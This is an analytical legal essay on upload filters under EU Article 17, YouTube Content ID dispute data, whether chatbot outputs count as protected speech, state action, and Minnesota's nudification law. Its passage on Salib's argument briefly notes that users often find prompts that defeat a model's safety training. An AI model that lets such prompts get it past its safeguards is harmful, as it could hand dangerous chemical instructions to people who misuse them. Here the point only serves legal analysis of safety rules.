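The thresholds protect people who borrow extracts much better than people who rework a whole song. The parodist who sings over a complete backing track is worse off than the reviewer because her video uses more than half of the song, so the presumption does not cover it even if she flags it. German law still forbids the platform to block a lawful parody, but if the filter blocks hers anyway, she has to complain and wait up to a week.

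### The Commission's guidance and the other national laws

The Commission issued its guidance on Article 17 in June 2021, ten months before the judgment in *Poland v Parliament*. According to *Commission unveils Article 17 Guidance* (2021), the Commission advised limiting automatic blocking to "manifestly infringing" uploads, such as exact or slightly altered copies of all or a large part of a work. Other uploads should in principle go online, and a person can review them if the copyright holder objects. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, notes in *A closer look at the final Commission guidance* that the Commission also rejected blocking everything first and restoring lawful uploads later.

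On these principles, the film review would go online. But the final guidance added an exception that was not in the draft. Copyright holders can "earmark" works if unauthorised copies could cause them significant economic harm. Platforms should then take extra care, for instance by having a person check a matching upload before it appears. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *European Commission back-tracks on user rights in Article 17 Guidance* predicted that copyright holders would earmark all or most of their works, which would leave the principles with little effect.

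The incentives make that prediction plausible. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission* reports that, under the guidance, a platform that ignores an earmark and publishes an upload should be presumed to have broken its duties unless it proves otherwise. If the film company had earmarked a new release, the platform would have to pay someone to watch the review quickly or hold it back. Germany's exception for trusted copyright holders serves a similar purpose but is narrower, because a person has to examine each upload first, whereas an earmark covers every future upload that uses the work.

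The guidance is not legally binding, and the Commission said it might need to review the text after the judgment. Member states could therefore follow it, write their own rules or copy the directive. Ireland's 2021 regulations, for example, largely repeat the wording of Article 17. They require lawful uploads to stay available but give platforms no threshold or flag for deciding how to treat an upload before anyone complains. Italian law, unlike German law, keeps a disputed upload offline while the platform considers the user's complaint.

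After the judgment, EDRi reported that Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who had campaigned against upload filters, thought only the German and Austrian laws complied with it. He thought Italy and Spain would have to amend theirs. Rosati, by contrast, thinks the German and Austrian additions breach EU law. Copying the directive's text into national law avoids her objection, but it leaves each platform to design the safeguards that the Court said member states and platforms must provide.

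### Few disputes, but many successful ones

YouTube publishes the most detailed figures on a working upload filter, but they are global, so they cannot isolate the effect of Article 17. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest totals. Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. When claimants rejected their disputes, uploaders won 75% of the appeals they made.

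Uploaders defeated about 8.7 million claims in a year, roughly 0.35% of the total. Both that proportion and the argument about what it means have hardly changed since the first report, which covered the first half of 2021.

YouTube, in *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, presented the low dispute rate as a feature of automatic copy-detection tools. Paul Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, took the same data as proof that over-blocking occurred. The digital-rights group EFF argued that users lack both the time and the money to press YouTube for improvements, and cannot protest by leaving because no other site can replace it.

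People also seem to dispute claims more often when they lose the video itself. Copyright holders chose to take the advertising revenue in more than 90% of claims in 2025, so most claims left the video online. Someone who posts a holiday video with a song in the background may not care who earns a few cents from it. By contrast, TorrentFreak reports that uploaders appealed 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's web form, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID. Part of the difference may come from false claims of ownership, since anyone can use the form and YouTube's reviewers thought more than 6% of the requests made through it were probably false.

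The success rate is also ambiguous. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* explains that uploaders typically win because the claimant drops the claim or does not reply in time. Some of those claims were surely wrong, but a record company may also let a valid claim lapse because the video has few views. Claimants have 30 days to reply, more than four times as long as a German platform has to decide a complaint.

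YouTube sometimes blocks a video even when the copyright holder only wanted its revenue. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, a Short (a vertical video) of one to three minutes is blocked for as long as it has an active claim. A two-minute joke with ten seconds of a song in it, posted in Germany for fun, would probably meet the conditions for the presumption. If YouTube applied its general rule unchanged in Germany, blocking that video would be hard to reconcile with German law.

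### Testing the filter from outside

Researchers can avoid the problem of unreported errors by uploading music themselves. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos to YouTube and recorded which ones Content ID flagged. It flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged.

This is consistent with the low dispute rate because the two figures have different denominators. Suppose users upload 1,000 videos containing protected music and 100 containing music that anyone may use, a mix invented for illustration. At the rates in the study, Content ID would flag 550 of the first group and 45 of the second, making 595 claims, of which about 8% would be wrong. If only two of the 45 wrongly flagged users disputed the claim and won, successful disputes would be about 0.3% of claims, close to YouTube's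 real figure, even with a false positive rate of 45%.

The 45% depends on the music the researchers chose, so it can't be applied to YouTube as a whole. A flag usually diverts money instead of blocking the video. The study does not show how Content ID treats parody or quotation. Bechtold and colleagues describe the technology as advanced and attribute the wrong flags to "copyright trolls", people who claim music they have no right to. They also found that the system served major record labels better than independent ones, which they blamed on YouTube's rules about who may use it.

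Even a perfectly accurate matching tool will block lawful music if someone gives the platform false ownership information. In October 2026, a company called Media Nov Records made a copyright claim on Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain, and YouTube removed her video. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), YouTube rejected both of Shokin's appeals, and Media Nov withdrew the claim within minutes of an email from a journalist. IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026) also reports the withdrawal.

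Few musicians can count on a journalist's help, but some creators post videos about their disputes to attract attention themselves. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) studies this practice as a way of challenging YouTube's power over its users.

Under Germany's law, anyone who deliberately or carelessly demands that a platform block a public-domain work must compensate the user and the platform. The platform must suspend claimants who do this repeatedly and try to prevent the work from being blocked again. These penalties could deter a company with assets in Germany, but to get compensation, a user would have to find the claimant and prove a loss, and the loss from most blocked videos is small.

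### What the Digital Services Act data can show

Since 2023, the Digital Services Act has required large platforms to send the Commission a statement of reasons each time they remove or restrict a post, and the Commission publishes these in a database. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) analysed 156 million statements from two months in 2023. Platforms used automated tools to find most of the posts and decide what to do with them, although X reported using none. The number of decisions per user varied greatly between platforms.

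The database records which restrictions were automated and the reason the platform gave, but not whether that reason was right. A wrongly blocked parody and a pirated film can produce identical entries, and lawful posts that the filter allowed do not appear, so researchers cannot calculate a false positive rate from the database. For that, they would need lawyers to judge a random sample of uploads, including those the filter allowed.

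German law gives academic researchers a right to data on how platforms detect and block uploads, unless the platform has stronger interests in keeping the data private. Researchers may have to pay the platform's costs. The data could be more useful than another count of removals if they are detailed enough for researchers to examine individual decisions.

### Courts and the Commission's review

Users who go to court face a similar lack of evidence. EDRi pointed out after the judgment that users may need to know how a filter works to show that it cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads, and that companies protect this information as a trade secret. One wrongly blocked video is far from enough to prove that the filter is inadequate. Germany allows users' associations to sue a platform that repeatedly blocks lawful uploads, so an association can collect many cases and present them together.

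Copyright holders have less difficulty. In February 2024, in an early case under the German law, a Munich court ruled against TikTok, finding that it had not made its best efforts to license content from a film company and so could not rely on the law's protection from liability. The ruling enforced a platform's duty to copyright holders but did not test the protections for users.

The EU could write clearer safeguards into Article 17 itself. The directive scheduled a review for June 2026 at the earliest, and *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026) announced a call for evidence in May on the effects of the 2019 rules, supported by an external study. The Authors' Rights Initiative's *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright* (2026) counted 432 responses. But Szczepanski's *Copyright* (2026) reported that the Commission would rather start a separate,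 targeted initiative on subjects such as generative AI and live piracy than reopen a directive that had caused a bitter fight. The rules on upload filters may therefore stay the same for some time.

### Which safeguards changed what people could post?

Germany's presumption is the safeguard most likely to have made a difference, because it applies before a platform blocks an upload and removes the platform's main reason for blocking doubtful extracts. No one knows how many uploads it has kept online. To find out, researchers would need to count the videos in Germany that a filter matched but the platform still published, and compare them with the same platform's decisions in a country such as Ireland.

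Uploaders defeat millions of claims a year on YouTube, so complaint procedures have helped some people. But YouTube had a dispute process long before Article 17, so most of those results are not due to the directive.

The general ban on blocking lawful uploads has probably had the least effect where national law merely repeats it. A platform can copy the ban into its terms without changing any match threshold, and an outsider who suspects this has few ways to prove it.

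## Are AI outputs protected expression, and whose?

American and European free-speech law probably covers most AI outputs, mainly because chatbot users have a right to receive information. It is harder to say whether anyone also speaks through those outputs, and courts have only begun to consider it. Both bodies of law protect expression, so if a chatbot's parody is nobody's expression, a state might be able to order companies to block it almost as easily as it sets standards for car brakes.

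The right could belong to the company that built the chatbot, to the user who wants to publish the parody, or to that user as a reader. The AI has no claim under current American law. Salib points out in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that courts have refused constitutional rights to every non-human that has sought them, including a talking cat. Corporations have such rights only because people own them and work for them.

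### The company as editor

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social media platforms could moderate users' posts. The majority reasoned that platforms make editorial choices when they rank, label or block posts, and that the First Amendment protects those choices even though other people wrote the posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Its discussion of editorial choice was therefore guidance for those courts and did not decide the cases.

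*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, applies this reasoning to chatbots. An AI company selects the training data, sets the goals of training and decides what the chatbot should refuse. Barthold's example is Google's image generator, which produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. Critics blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and Google changed the system. Barthold thinks people cared only because they regarded the outputs as Google's expression. The episode shows that a company can shape what its system tends to produce, but it is an awkward example of a company expressing its own views, since Google apparently didn't want those pictures.

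Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) are more cautious in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. They compare an AI company to a publisher that hires reporters and sets procedures to produce reliable news. But they worry that this argument "may prove too much", since companies do many things that influence their speech, such as firing people, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect all of them. A company's staff also usually haven't written or even seen a given output. They conclude that whether outputs are the company's own protected speech may be a hard question, and that users' rights may make it unnecessary to answer.

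Salib rejects the company's claim altogether. The designer of a video game about a border guard in a totalitarian state works to make every scene convey her message, while the developers of a chatbot want it to be able to say almost anything. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though probably nobody at OpenAI had anything to say about them. He argues that training a model to be polite does not make its words the developer's, just as parents are not speaking when a child they taught to be kind says something kind.

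This objection is strong against treating every answer as the company's message, but weaker when applied to filters. A company that bans full song lyrics and builds a tool to find them has made a specific decision about what it will not publish. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, similarly thought, in a separate opinion, that the First Amendment protects people's decision to exclude a certain message when they use an algorithm to find it, even if software does most of the deleting. But she was unsure whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company tells an AI to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to determine what is hateful.

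A tool that blocks any reply containing more than a set number of words from a song resembles Barrett's first example. A model that has learned from thousands of ratings to refuse anything "harmful" is closer to the second. Salib accepts that rating a model's answers during training might express the rater's opinions, but he thinks it is more like rejecting a faulty brake part in a factory. That comparison suits a filter for garbled text better than a filter for lawful political jokes. A company that blocks lyrics only because it fears a lawsuit can still be acting as an editor, just as newspapers are when they cut passages on their lawyers' advice.

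### The user as speaker

A user might supply the story about the landlord, the rhyme scheme and half the lines, and ask the chatbot to finish the song. In a 2023 draft that Salib quotes, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that if the government forbids the result, it is regulating the person, because the AI is only "the person's instrument". The published version, *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024), also finds serious constitutional problems with any restriction on AI that affects human speakers and writers.

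Salib replies that users mostly talk to a chatbot rather than speak through it. He asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and it mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. If a friend had written the poem at his request, the mistake would have been the friend's, not his. In his view, users make an output their own only when they adopt it, for instance by posting it online. An output filter acts before users can adopt the output, so on this account it blocks nothing they have said.

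Volokh and colleagues suggest that the First Amendment could protect someone who uses a chatbot to draft a song, even before that person has said anything. They draw on decisions by several federal appeals courts that people have a right to film the police in public, partly because the recording helps them speak later. Someone filming has not yet said anything either, and may never publish the film.

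Salib agrees that AI can be a tool for speech, but he would give it only the weaker protection that courts give to the use of loudspeakers. But loudspeaker rules usually apply whatever the message is. A city can limit a loudspeaker's volume, but a ban on playing parodies through it would be aimed at the parodies, and an output filter also blocks material based on its content. The user therefore has a fairly good claim as a speaker for the half-written song, but a much weaker one for a request such as "tell me something funny", where the user has contributed almost nothing.

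### The user as reader

A reader's First Amendment claim does not depend on who wrote the text. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont had sued over a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him, and the Court held that the law burdened the addressee's First Amendment rights. Volokh and colleagues stress that the sender was a foreign government and that the Court did not rely on the sender's rights. They add that dead authors have no constitutional rights either, but a ban on Machiavelli would still violate his readers' rights.

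Barthold also relies on *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance made booksellers criminally liable for having an obscene book in the shop, even if they did not know what was in it. The Court reasoned that a bookseller facing this risk would stock only books he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books he had not. An AI company that is liable for every unlawful output has a similar reason to block doubtful replies. *Smith* has limits as a precedent for AI outputs, however, because the books had human authors and the ordinance punished booksellers who were not at fault.

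Salib accepts that readers have rights but thinks they are weak when the speaker has none. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government had refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Court recognised the academics' interest in hearing him but was satisfied with a "legitimate and bona fide" reason for the refusal. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court upheld a California rule against face-to-face press interviews with particular prisoners. Salib notes that a similar ban on ordinary people would probably have counted as a prior restraint. He concludes that the government should be able to restrict AI outputs for any genuine and legitimate reason.

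One case arose at the border and the other in a prison, where courts usually defer to officials. Salib anticipates part of this objection. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), a union organiser accused of communist links successfully fought deportation. He already lived in the United States, so he had free-speech rights of his own. Since *Bridges* and the border case both concerned immigration, Salib infers that the speaker's rights explain the different results. But that does not show that readers' rights are equally weak outside immigration and prisons.

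The visa refusal also kept out a person, but Americans could still read his books. An output filter withholds the text itself, as the Post Office did in *Lamont*. Salib thinks *Lamont* was mainly about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, but the Court referred to the addressee's rights in its reasoning. *Lamont* therefore seems the better guide, and the reader's claim is the strongest of the three. Sunstein also thinks readers' rights are crucial, though he acknowledges that courts have not yet decided whether those rights cover AI outputs when no human is speaking.

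### Why Salib wants outputs to be unprotected

Salib is worried about catastrophes. If outputs are protected speech, a law that forbids some of them because of their content must usually pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. A ban on instructions for making the nerve agent VX might pass. But users often find prompts that defeat a model's safety training, and a model that readily explains how to make tear gas or rat poison may be easy to trick into explaining VX. Salib therefore wants the law to cover a "buffer zone" of less dangerous outputs, but he fears courts would find such a law too broad. The constitutional test for incitement would be no easier to meet, because it depends on what the speaker intended.

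A buffer zone deliberately over-blocks, so some of the blocked answers would be lawful and useful, for example to someone who works in pest control. Blocking them might be reasonable to prevent a chemical attack, but strict scrutiny would make the government justify it, and Salib's test would require much less. His test could also allow rules that have nothing to do with safety. The visa law in *Kleindienst* excluded people for advocating communist doctrine, and the Court let the refusal stand. A government that wanted chatbots to avoid criticising it might try to rely on that precedent.

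Sunstein offers a narrower way to regulate. He argues that speech the First Amendment does not protect when it comes from a person, such as libel, child pornography or copyright infringement, is also unprotected when it comes from AI, so a law requiring developers to prevent such outputs might be constitutional. A law that simply banned all "unprotected" AI speech, he adds, could be too vague because the doctrine is so complicated. His approach would not permit Salib's buffer zone, though a filter that developers built to comply could still block the lawful parody.

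### The first court rulings

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

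In May 2025 Conway let most of the case continue. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind most chatbots). The company had compared its service to other media that the First Amendment protects, such as video games, but in her view it had not explained how they were alike. She used Barrett's opinion in *Moody* to ask whether a human had made an expressive choice.

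Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. Courthouse News reported this as a ruling that the company's models "are not speech", which goes further than the words it quotes. MLex, a legal news service, reported that she left the company to support its argument with evidence as the case went on. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University reported that she also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". This was only a partial win, because that right would not help if she later decided that the outputs were not speech.

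Several free-speech advocates criticised the ruling. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said the ruling was wrong. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that the issue had profound implications for free speech. Barthold objects to the search for a human choice behind each output. He writes that Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, but nobody doubts that the First Amendment protects his paintings. But Pollock chose the paint and looked at the result before showing it, whereas an AI company does not look at each reply.

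The case later settled, so Conway never decided whether the outputs were speech. OpenAI has since raised a free-speech defence in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the attack has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Even if the court accepts that ChatGPT's replies were speech, she might win, because the First Amendment does not protect all speech from liability.

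An August 2026 ruling on social media may matter more for filters. Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused a request by Meta, YouTube and TikTok to suspend a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a highly critical commentary, quotes his finding that the companies had not yet shown that their feeds were "expressive". The feeds rely on predictions of what each user will find interesting, and he did not consider the decision to rely on them an expressive judgment. Techdirt reads the ruling as protecting a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one.

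A chatbot's model predicts a suitable reply to each prompt, much as a platform's feed predicts a suitable video. Its output filter blocks material that the company has decided to exclude, as a platform's content moderation does. If courts applied Davila's distinction to AI, a company could have a constitutional right to its chatbot's refusals but not to its answers. However, his ruling was only preliminary and did not concern AI outputs.

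### What each answer means for a filter in the United States

Who holds the right to free expression determines who can object to laws that require companies to filter outputs and to laws that stop companies from refusing lawful requests.

| Whose right is it? | A law that requires a filter | A law that limits refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The company's, as editor | The company can object | The company can object |
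| The user's, as speaker or reader | The user can object, and perhaps the company on the user's behalf | The law helps the user |
| Nobody's | The state needs only a legitimate reason | The state needs only a legitimate reason |

If guardrails are the company's speech, the First Amendment protects a voluntary filter even if it blocks many lawful parodies. A state that ordered the company to make its chatbot write every lawful parody would face the same First Amendment objection that Texas and Florida faced in *Moody*. Users could not invoke their own First Amendment rights against a private company.

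In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) considers this a mistake. She argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has shifted from protecting the circulation of information to protecting editors' control over what they publish. She thinks current doctrine protects both AI-generated content and a platform's moderation, but is moving away from the democratic purposes of free speech. Filters illustrate the conflict, because an editor who exercises the right to block content reduces what readers receive.

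The user's right matters most when the company does not want to challenge a law that requires a filter. The company may prefer to install the filter and avoid the cost of a lawsuit, as Rhode Island's book distributors preferred to return the listed titles. If only the company had rights, nobody else could challenge the law. Courts would also have little reason to demand the prompt judicial review that *Freedman* required if the outputs were nobody's protected speech.

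### The right to receive information in Europe

European lawyers have paid less attention to whether software can produce protected speech. Bassini (2025), in *Speech without a Speaker*, suggests two reasons. Article 10 of the European Convention and Article 11 of the Charter give freedom of expression to "everyone", which puts the focus on who holds the right. EU law also protected platforms from liability on the assumption that they were neutral intermediaries, so a platform that claimed to be an editor risked losing that protection. An AI company could face a similar problem if it calls outputs its own expression but also wants the law to treat it as a host.

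Bassini thinks that relying on the reader's right to receive information avoids the need to identify a speaker. The First Amendment does not mention this right, but Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 11 of the EU Charter both do. In *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015), a Turkish court blocked all of YouTube because of ten pages. The law professors who complained were not the target of the order, but the European Court of Human Rights found that it violated their right to receive and impart information. The court has also extended the right to entertainment in some circumstances, which would help a user who asks for a comic song.

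People made the videos in *Cengiz*, and the European Court of Human Rights has not decided whether the case applies to AI outputs. Bassini argues that it does. The argument is plausible because a ban on information can harm readers in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. Article 11 of the Charter must give at least as much protection as Article 10 of the Convention. If the Court of Justice accepted Bassini's argument, it could review a law requiring output filters much as it reviewed Article 17 in *Poland v Parliament*.

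Whether the law covers AI outputs as expression matters less in Europe than in the United States. Bassini distinguishes coverage, where a court must examine a restriction, from protection, where the restriction fails. Even if outputs are covered, a state could forbid defamatory ones or keep chatbots out of school exams if the restriction was proportionate. Salib wants to keep outputs out of the most protected category because he expects strict scrutiny to defeat sensible safety rules. A European court could recognise the reader's right and still uphold a carefully limited rule on chemical weapons.

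European law may also give users slightly more help against a voluntary filter. In *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v. Sweden* (2008), a landlord evicted a family for refusing to remove the satellite dish they used to watch television in Arabic and Farsi. The Strasbourg court held that Sweden had failed to protect their right to receive information, even though the landlord was a private company. Few chatbot users could expect to win on this basis, because a refused parody is far less serious than the loss of a home and a user can usually try another chatbot.

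The Digital Services Act goes further. Article 14(4) requires covered services to consider users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, when they enforce their own terms. Bassini notes that legislators did not write the Act for generative AI, although Botero Arcila argues that parts of it could apply to chatbots as a kind of search engine. If that is right, a company would have to consider the parodist's freedom of expression even when it had chosen the filter itself. An American legislature imposing the same duty would first have to overcome the company's claim to be an editor.

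## When does a filter on AI outputs become the state's act?

In the United States, the government is responsible for a company's output filter if a law requires it or if officials threaten the company into installing it. The government is not responsible if officials only ask or persuade the company to install it. When a statute is at issue, EU judges instead consider whether it leaves companies any practical way to comply without a filter.

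### Filters that companies choose

In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment did not bind a private non-profit that ran New York's public-access television channels and had suspended two film-makers. A private body can count as the state if it performs a function that traditionally only governments perform, such as running elections, if the government compels the particular action, or if the two act jointly. The non-profit did not count as the state merely because the city had chosen it and it was closely regulated.

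A chatbot company that filters by its own choice is not a state actor, because writing parodies on request has never been something only governments did. A public university that ran the chatbot and set the filter itself would be one.

A voluntary filter can also help the police. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), the internet company AOL had compared customers' email attachments with a list of known child abuse images. Federal law required AOL to report any such images it found, but did not require it to look for them. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit held that AOL had not searched on the government's behalf. The ruling concerned searches, not speech, but it suggests that a duty to report bad requests does not make an AI company's own filter the state's act.

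### Officials who ask and officials who threaten

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) updated the rule from *Bantam Books*. Maria Vullo ran the New York department that supervises insurers. According to the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated breaches if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment.

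The test is whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at the official's power over the company, the wording and tone, any mention of consequences, and how the company understood the message. Officials may still criticise and persuade. A plaintiff who proves such a threat may still receive no compensation. In 2025, an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages.

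In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots had ranked Donald Trump worst among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records and suggested that the answers might be deceptive under consumer law. If a company had then trained its chatbot to refuse to rank presidents, a user could have argued that the refusal was the state's act, because Bailey had the power to investigate and had mentioned legal consequences.

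The user would also have to prove that the letter caused the refusal. Missouri had lost on this point a year earlier, in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that none of them had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue. They needed to link a particular official's pressure on a particular platform to the removal of their own posts, but the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun doing so before much of the contact with officials. To get an injunction, the plaintiffs also had to show that official pressure was likely to lead to such removals again.

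A chatbot user will find this even harder, because companies rarely explain what caused a refusal, let alone why they changed a setting. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* also argued that they had lost the chance to read other people's posts. The Court replied that a listener needs a concrete connection to a particular speaker. A user whose own request failed has a more definite grievance than someone who hoped to read strangers' posts, but it is unclear how the rule applies when there is no human speaker.

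Voluntary commitments fall between a request and a threat. In September 2026 AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. These commitments do not name any output that a chatbot must refuse, so they do not make the companies' filters the state's act. That would change if an official warned a company that it would lose contracts unless it blocked certain lawful answers, or if officials and the company drew up the list of blocked subjects together. Even then, a user's claim could fail on causation if the company would have blocked the answers anyway.

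### Minnesota's penalty for an image tool

Minnesota has gone further and made companies liable for what their tools produce. Its 2026 law, HF 1606, targets "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic fake nudes of real people. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts the testimony of Jessica Guistolise. A friend she had trusted for more than twenty years had used a family photo from her private Facebook account to make pornographic images and videos of her, and had done the same to over 80 other women.

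Under the text in the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service must not let a user nudify an image with it, or do so on the user's behalf. An image is nudified if:

- it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show;
- it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person.

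The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. People shown in the images can sue for an injunction, punitive damages and up to three times their losses. Tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill to use are exempt.

Under Minnesota's HF 1606, the company is liable even if it did not know about the image and had tried to prevent it. Minnesota's earlier law on election deepfakes is narrower, applying to people who spread a deepfake and who know, or reasonably should know, that it is one, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes HF 1606 as part of a shift from punishing users to restricting tools. It adds that Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at operators.

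A company that sells only a nudification app can close it, but a company with a general image editor has to check what the editor produces. Suppose, with invented figures, that people in Minnesota make a million edits a year, that 2,000 of them are attempts to undress someone, and that the filter stops 99.5% of those attempts. The remaining ten would expose the company to penalties of up to $5 million. A stricter setting that let through only five would save the company up to $2.5 million, even if it blocked thousands of harmless beach photographs, because the law imposes no penalty for that.

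xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar prediction when it sued over the law. MPR News (2026) reported that it planned to limit its services in Minnesota. It said that satirical images and restored family photographs would suffer because the law "leaves x.AI no choice". The company has an obvious interest in saying so. Minnesota replied that the law does not cover restored family photographs and that xAI can switch off the offending feature selectively. Both points may be correct, but a filter can still block a lawful photograph by mistake, and the state's brief gave no estimate of how often that would happen.

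### A prior restraint, or a penalty that makes filtering unavoidable?

HF 1606 is probably not a prior restraint under the definition in *Alexander*. No official inspects images in advance, and the penalty comes after the tool has made one. xAI has not based its case on prior restraint either. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI claims that the law restricts speech because of its content and is overbroad. In an overbreadth claim, the challenger asks a court to strike down a whole law because it covers a lot of protected speech relative to the speech it may lawfully restrict.

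In practice, however, the company can comply only by filtering pictures before users see them. A newspaper editor who fears a fine can read an article, decide that it is lawful and print it, but no one at xAI looks at each picture, so software has to decide within seconds. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* argues that liability will therefore push developers towards "blunt tools" that may close off whole subjects.

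Minnesota's own arguments support this description. In its brief, the state contrasts "upstream" solutions with "downstream" ones that act only after someone has made the image, and compares the downstream ones to setting out buckets instead of stopping a leak. The state also argues that a tool disseminates an image as soon as it delivers the image to the user who requested it. On that view, if the company corrects a mistake only after delivery, it has already broken the law.

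A court could follow *Near* and judge HF 1606 by its effect. But the judge in *Near* had issued an order against a named newspaper, and Pennsylvania's officials had told internet providers what to block. HF 1606 looks more like the booksellers' ordinance in *Smith v. California*, and is best described as a penalty after the fact that makes a filter unavoidable. xAI can challenge the law without the prior restraint label, because a statute is an act of the state. Without that label, it loses the heavy presumption against the law and any claim to the *Freedman* safeguards.

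### What xAI and Minnesota disagree about

Minnesota argues that xAI has no free-speech claim of its own because offering an image tool is conduct and only the users speak. It adds that xAI cannot bring a claim on the users' behalf because its own rules forbid nudification, which sets its interests against theirs. xAI's interests do conflict with those of users who want to make nude images of their classmates. But users whose lawful pictures the filter would block have the strongest constitutional complaint, and xAI's interests match theirs fairly well. If the courts accepted the state's argument, those users would have to sue for themselves, and few people would go to court over one refused edit.

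The state also argues that the law regulates a tool rather than content, which would subject it to a less demanding constitutional test. It cites a decision that compared software for breaking digital locks to lock picks. The comparison is weak here because whether xAI has broken the law depends entirely on what the picture shows, so a filter that enforces the law has to examine the picture too.

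The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about lawful images. The law has no exception for consent. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) quotes Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator and no admirer of Musk, who thinks it would be illegal for xAI's chatbot Grok to edit a photo of her in a sundress to show her in a bikini, even at her own request. The law's definition of an intimate part, taken from Minnesota's criminal code, includes the inner thigh. On consensual nudes, the state answered that an adult who wants a nude photo of herself can take one.

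The state gave a similar answer on satire. xAI gave the example of a male politician turned into a shirtless strongman. The state replied that people could make the picture in Photoshop, and that parody is exempt anyway because no reasonable person would believe it. That argument may cover an absurd cartoon, but it is harder to apply to a realistic picture of a shirtless politician, since viewers may understand the joke and still believe that the chest is his. A filter would have to predict how a court would rule, with $500,000 at stake only if it wrongly allows the picture.

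Minnesota already had a better model in its law against sharing private sexual images. The state's Supreme Court upheld that law in 2020, and Techdirt points out that the court relied on limits such as intent, lack of consent and exceptions for journalism. xAI argues that HF 1606 omits nearly all such limits and does not protect companies that police misuse. The state's best reply is that the older laws have not worked. They depend on someone finding the image and identifying who made it, and more than half of victims do not know who did. Minnesota also cites xAI's figures of more than 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children in 2026. These are good reasons to regulate the tools, but they do not explain why the law should cover pictures that people request of themselves.

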